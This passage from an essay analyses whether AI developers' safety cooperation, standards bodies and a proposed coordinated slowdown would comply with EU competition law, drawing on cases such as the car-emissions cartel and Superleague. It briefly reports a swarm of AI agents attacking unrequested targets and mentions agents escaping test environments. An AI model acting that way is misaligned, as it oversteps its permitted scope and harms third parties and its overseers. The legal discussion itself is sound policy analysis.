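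In 2023 the European Commission kept its favourable general view of standards, along with its concerns about lost price competition, blocked innovation and excluded companies. It also counts the terms for obtaining a quality mark as a standard and recognises that standards can affect a separate market for testing and certification. Both points matter for a body that certifies AI auditors, which has to check its rules against the 2023 guidelines because the four conditions above come from the version they replaced.

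### What developers share now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, already gives AI companies one way to cooperate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports outside safety research through a fund, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to share information between companies. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. Those details would be decisive under EU law, because the Forum could either filter the information independently or simply pass it between companies. Felstead also points to a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic worked together directly on an alignment evaluation exercise.

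In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that Lehane compared this to the long cooperation on safety between airlines and aircraft makers. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reported that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust exemption, while in Kitson's account he considered collective safety more important than obtaining one. In Europe, whether the collaboration complies with competition law depends on what the three companies tell one another, and the comparison with aviation doesn't settle that.

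The three companies also planned a joint standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies based the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms.

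Two features of the plan could cause trouble under the four conditions. The body's enforcement powers were still undefined, and if it could punish members, they might not be free to depart from the standards. Membership was also unsettled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, described fears that developers of open models would struggle to take part in setting the standards. If three leading companies wrote the entry test for their own market, they would find it hard to show that the process was fair to everyone else. However, a body that certified independent auditors would follow Hua and Belfield's main recommendation.

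The plan is also relevant to whether rivals need to inspect one another. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but 李 reported that some members of the working group doubted it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. If companies could prove that outside testers were scarce, they would have a stronger case for using competitors' staff, though that argument would be weaker for companies that could afford to train more testers.

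### Whether careful structuring is enough

Felstead, who writes about US law, is less confident than Hua and Belfield that companies can manage antitrust risk by designing their agreements carefully. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage useful collaboration, even if the companies would win. As evidence that laboratories worry about this, Felstead cites a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination is allowed. Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and legislation modelled on existing US frameworks for information sharing and joint research.

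Hua and Belfield accept that legal uncertainty could deter companies, so they and Felstead disagree mostly about the remedy. Hua and Belfield rely heavily on intermediaries, which Felstead also welcomes, but he thinks direct contact between laboratories allows deeper collaboration, binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. Hua and Belfield's approach loses little if an outside body can pass on almost everything that matters for safety. But if engineers must see a rival's system to understand a fault, companies would either lose much of the benefit or have to defend a direct exchange.

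Felstead's evidence shows that a laboratory wanted guidance, but not that it abandoned a useful project. The collaboration that OpenAI announced in 2026 suggests that uncertainty does not prevent all collaboration, at least among companies that can afford good lawyers. The argument also does not fully apply to Europe. The US agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, whereas the European Commission publishes detailed guidance with worked examples and a self-assessment chart. However, none of those examples concerns AI safety, and the Commission warns that companies cannot use its guidelines as a "checklist".

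## The 2026 proposals to slow AI under current EU law

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began to publicly discuss slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

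Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei did not ask anyone to halt training, but he called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.

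On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on anti-competitive agreements, and want an injunction and triple damages. The case concerns only US law, and its claims are unproven.

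The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. Stan explains that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's reply as the acceptance, and OpenAI's statement that it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind as confirmation of the deal. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they present the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. That argument may discourage other companies from raising the legal question openly. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

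AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

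### The response in Brussels

On 17 September, the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that competition in AI reduces risk and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. She was speaking generally, not ruling on any agreement. But companies that want an exemption for a slowdown would have to persuade her department that limiting competition can reduce risk.

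A day earlier, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had sounded more sympathetic. She said the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). The two positions are compatible if public authorities set the pace and the companies keep competing within that limit.

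A US waiver would not bind the Commission, and Ribera seems unlikely to defer to one. Earlier that week, she had argued that the EU must keep its rules for big technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened an Article 101 inquiry into the slowdown, and no complaint to it seems to be public. The European scrutiny that *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes concerned market power, including the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

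### The car emissions decision

The closest EU precedent is case AT.40178, decided in July 2021, a few months after *AI & Antitrust*. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for limiting technical development. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that the others were unlikely to clean exhaust much better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so. The Commission treated this as a restriction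 by object, although it did not find that the carmakers had fixed prices or divided up customers.

The Commission condemned only part of the engineers' cooperation. It told the companies that it had no concerns about a standard filler neck for the tank, their discussions of AdBlue quality or their joint development of dosing software.

The decision is good evidence for those who think existing law can separate genuine safety work from collusion, since the Commission distinguished the two within a single programme of cooperation. Those who want clearer guidance can also cite it. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because it had never before condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and the carmakers learned which cooperation was illegal only after they had engaged in it.

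### Public-interest aims after the Superleague ruling

On 21 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that an agreement that restricts competition by object cannot fall outside Article 101(1) because of its purpose, however good. That argument had succeeded for the Dutch bar in *Wouters*.

*European Superleague* concerned rules that let FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, refuse to authorise new competitions and punish clubs and players who joined them. *International Skating Union* concerned similar rules under which speed skaters faced long bans for entering unauthorised events. In both cases, the governing bodies said they were protecting their sport. The Court accepted that requiring prior approval can serve legitimate aims. But the bodies were judging their own potential competitors, and no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria limited their powers.

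The Court held that the *Wouters* argument is available only for agreements that restrict competition by effect. If an agreement restricts competition by object, its defenders must rely on Article 101(3).

The rulings are also relevant to the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up. If that body could stop a rival from releasing a model, it would have much the same power as the sports federations.

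### Benefits to people outside the market

Hua and Belfield believed that safety benefits had to reach the users of the technology to count. The European Commission has since relaxed this position slightly, in a chapter on sustainability in its 2023 guidelines. It recognises three kinds of benefit:

- A buyer may get a better or cheaper product.
- A buyer may value a product's effect on others, as when people pay more for a washing liquid that pollutes rivers less. The companies need evidence that buyers really would pay.
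- A "collective benefit" reaches a wider part of society, whether or not individual buyers care about it.

A collective benefit counts only if the companies show who benefits, that the buyers belong to that group or largely overlap with it, and that the buyers' share of the benefit outweighs the harm they suffer. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so the benefit can count. Growing sustainable cotton uses less water and fewer chemicals, but the Europeans who buy the clothes mostly live far from the fields, so the overlap is probably too small.

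AI safety could plausibly fall within this chapter. Its list of sustainability aims is open-ended and includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, and an agreement that prevented attacks on hospitals or power grids would serve both. However, the Commission wrote the chapter to support the Green Deal, its environmental programme, and does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI there.

The overlap may be easier to prove, because general-purpose AI has so many users that a large share of the people a catastrophe would harm are also customers. That makes the case closer to the fuel example than the cotton one. The size of the benefit is much harder to prove. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among manufacturers to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, after estimating that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. It could base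 that estimate on electricity savings, but AI companies have no comparable measurement.

### A six-month pause by three developers

Suppose three developers that together hold 70% of the market for advanced AI models sign a pact in January. For six months, none of them will train a model expected to score above an agreed level on a set of capability tests. An auditor will check their computing records. They will still sell their existing models, train models below that level and set their own prices. Two rivals with the remaining 30% refuse to join.

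No authority has ruled on such a pact. The rules below are existing law or Commission guidance, but every conclusion about the three developers is an inference from those rules.

The signed pact is clearly an agreement between undertakings. If each developer had only announced that it would pause provided the others did, the *Buist* plaintiffs' theory that an offer and acceptance were made in public could support a claim of concerted practice in Europe.

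The developers would find it hard to build a reliable pause from separate announcements. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the commitments, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. He considers a version in which each developer contracts separately with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this easier to defend under US law, though one company's failed test could still suppress another's output. The same problem would arise in Europe, especially if each developer signed knowing that the others would.

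The pact would probably be a restriction by object because it limits technical development in the quality on which AI companies compete hardest. Making the pact temporary would not change this, as in the Irish beef case.

The developers' best reply is that they are holding back a hazard, not a safeguard as the carmakers did. They can still compete on safety and would have more time to do so. The Commission's sustainability chapter gives them some support. If companies show that an agreement's main object is a sustainability aim, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by its nature, the Commission must examine its effects. The developers would need evidence from the time they made the pact, such as test results showing a fault they could not yet control. An authority could answer that customers want more capable models, and that three companies with 70% of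 the market have agreed not to train them.

US law has a similar category of conduct that is illegal "per se", meaning that courts do not consider any justification for it. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction, which falls into this category. The argument applies only partly to EU law, because the developers could still try to meet the conditions of Article 101(3).

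The developers would first have to show what real benefit they could achieve in six months. Amodei argues that current models can already teach researchers a great deal about alignment, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. An authority would want more than this general theory of why time might help. The developers' case would be stronger if they had found a specific fault, assigned named teams to fix it and agreed on a test that would show when they had succeeded. They would also have to explain why the same teams could not do this work while other staff trained the next model.

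US opponents of a waiver have another objection that is weaker in Europe. In a 1978 case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition endangered public safety. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, said this ruling arguably prevents US agencies from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. Article 101(3), by contrast, requires benefits to be weighed against harm, but only within its four conditions.

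**A fair share for consumers.** Suppose, using invented figures, that the delay costs customers €3 billion in lost services but reduces the chance of a €2 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit is €4 billion. If customers would have suffered 80% of the damage, their share of the benefit is €3.2 billion, which exceeds their loss, so the pact passes. If they would have suffered only half, their share is €2 billion and the pact fails, even though society as a whole gains more than customers lose.

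The result is just as sensitive to the probability. If the pause reduces the chance of disaster by one in 1,000, the customers' share at 80% falls to €1.6 billion, and the pact fails again. Nobody can currently distinguish between those two probabilities with evidence that would satisfy a court. The developers bear the burden of proof, so they would lose if the matter remained in doubt.

The case for coordination is strongest on indispensability. Felstead reports Anthropic's argument that a company pausing alone would change who leads without giving society time to deliberate. The Commission's guidelines recognise a related problem, the "first mover disadvantage", in which a company that invests in a more sustainable product loses out to rivals that do not. The developers could argue that this is why they need one another's promises.

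The developers would still have to justify every term of the pact. An authority could ask why the pause lasts six months rather than until they fix the fault, or why they stop training when they could delay only the release. Delaying the release would not be enough if the danger arises during training, as with agents that escape from a test environment. The authority could also cite Amodei, who wants companies to take adequate time over safety and let outsiders confirm it, but doesn't think this requires them to halt training. If embedded evaluators could give the same protection, the developers could not justify the pact.

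Hua and Belfield's catch-22 is less severe for a short pause than for an Assist Clause. Under the sustainability chapter, an agreement may cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price. Companies may even eliminate competition for a limited time if this does not affect competition afterwards. The three developers still compete on price and service, and two outsiders can train whatever they like. But six months is a long time in AI, and an authority might find that the pause had permanently changed how the leading companies rank.

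Some critics suspect that the proposals to slow AI would shield incumbents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its head proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The same suspicion applies equally in Europe, because three companies that stop an expensive race save the cost of training and can keep selling their existing models without fear that one of the others will release a better one.

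This pact would do little to protect the three developers from outside competitors, because it would give the two remaining rivals six months to catch up. The danger to newcomers would be greater if the developers persuaded customers or cloud providers to refuse any model above the threshold, or wrote the threshold into a standard that everyone had to follow.

On these facts, the pact would probably be unlawful. Its greatest weaknesses are the weak evidence of benefit and the existence of less restrictive alternatives. A pause would have a better chance of being lawful, though still an uncertain one, if it were triggered by a specific fault and ended when an independent tester confirmed the repair.

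### Asking for guidance, or for a law

In the United States, most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. Some suggested "business review letters", in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for setting anti-competitive standards. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing US procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

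Europe also has such a procedure, so Constantin's remark that it "has nobody to ask" is overstated. Under a notice adopted in October 2022, companies can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on a new or unresolved question about Article 101 if the question is important enough to justify the Commission's time. They can ask about an agreement they have not yet carried out if their plans are well advanced, but the Commission will not answer hypothetical questions. In July 2025, it issued letters about joint purchasing of electric equipment for ports and about carmakers negotiating patent licences together.

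The three developers could reasonably say that their question is new and important. They would have more trouble meeting the requirement that the Commission be able to answer it from the information they supply, without its own investigation. The Commission could probably say on that basis whether a particular way of sharing incident reports is lawful, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a pause would prevent a catastrophe.

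A letter also gives less protection than a waiver would. The Commission would not normally fine companies that relied on the letter in good faith, but the letter does not bind national courts or competition authorities, so customers could still sue. European damages compensate for the loss and are not tripled as they are in the United States. Asking for a letter also carries some risk, because the Commission can still open a case based on the facts the companies disclose.

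Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding legal duty to stop are not conspiring. The same argument holds in the EU if the law leaves the companies no choice. Encouragement from a public authority is not enough. If von der Leyen convened the laboratories and they agreed to pause for six months, Article 101 would still apply to their agreement.
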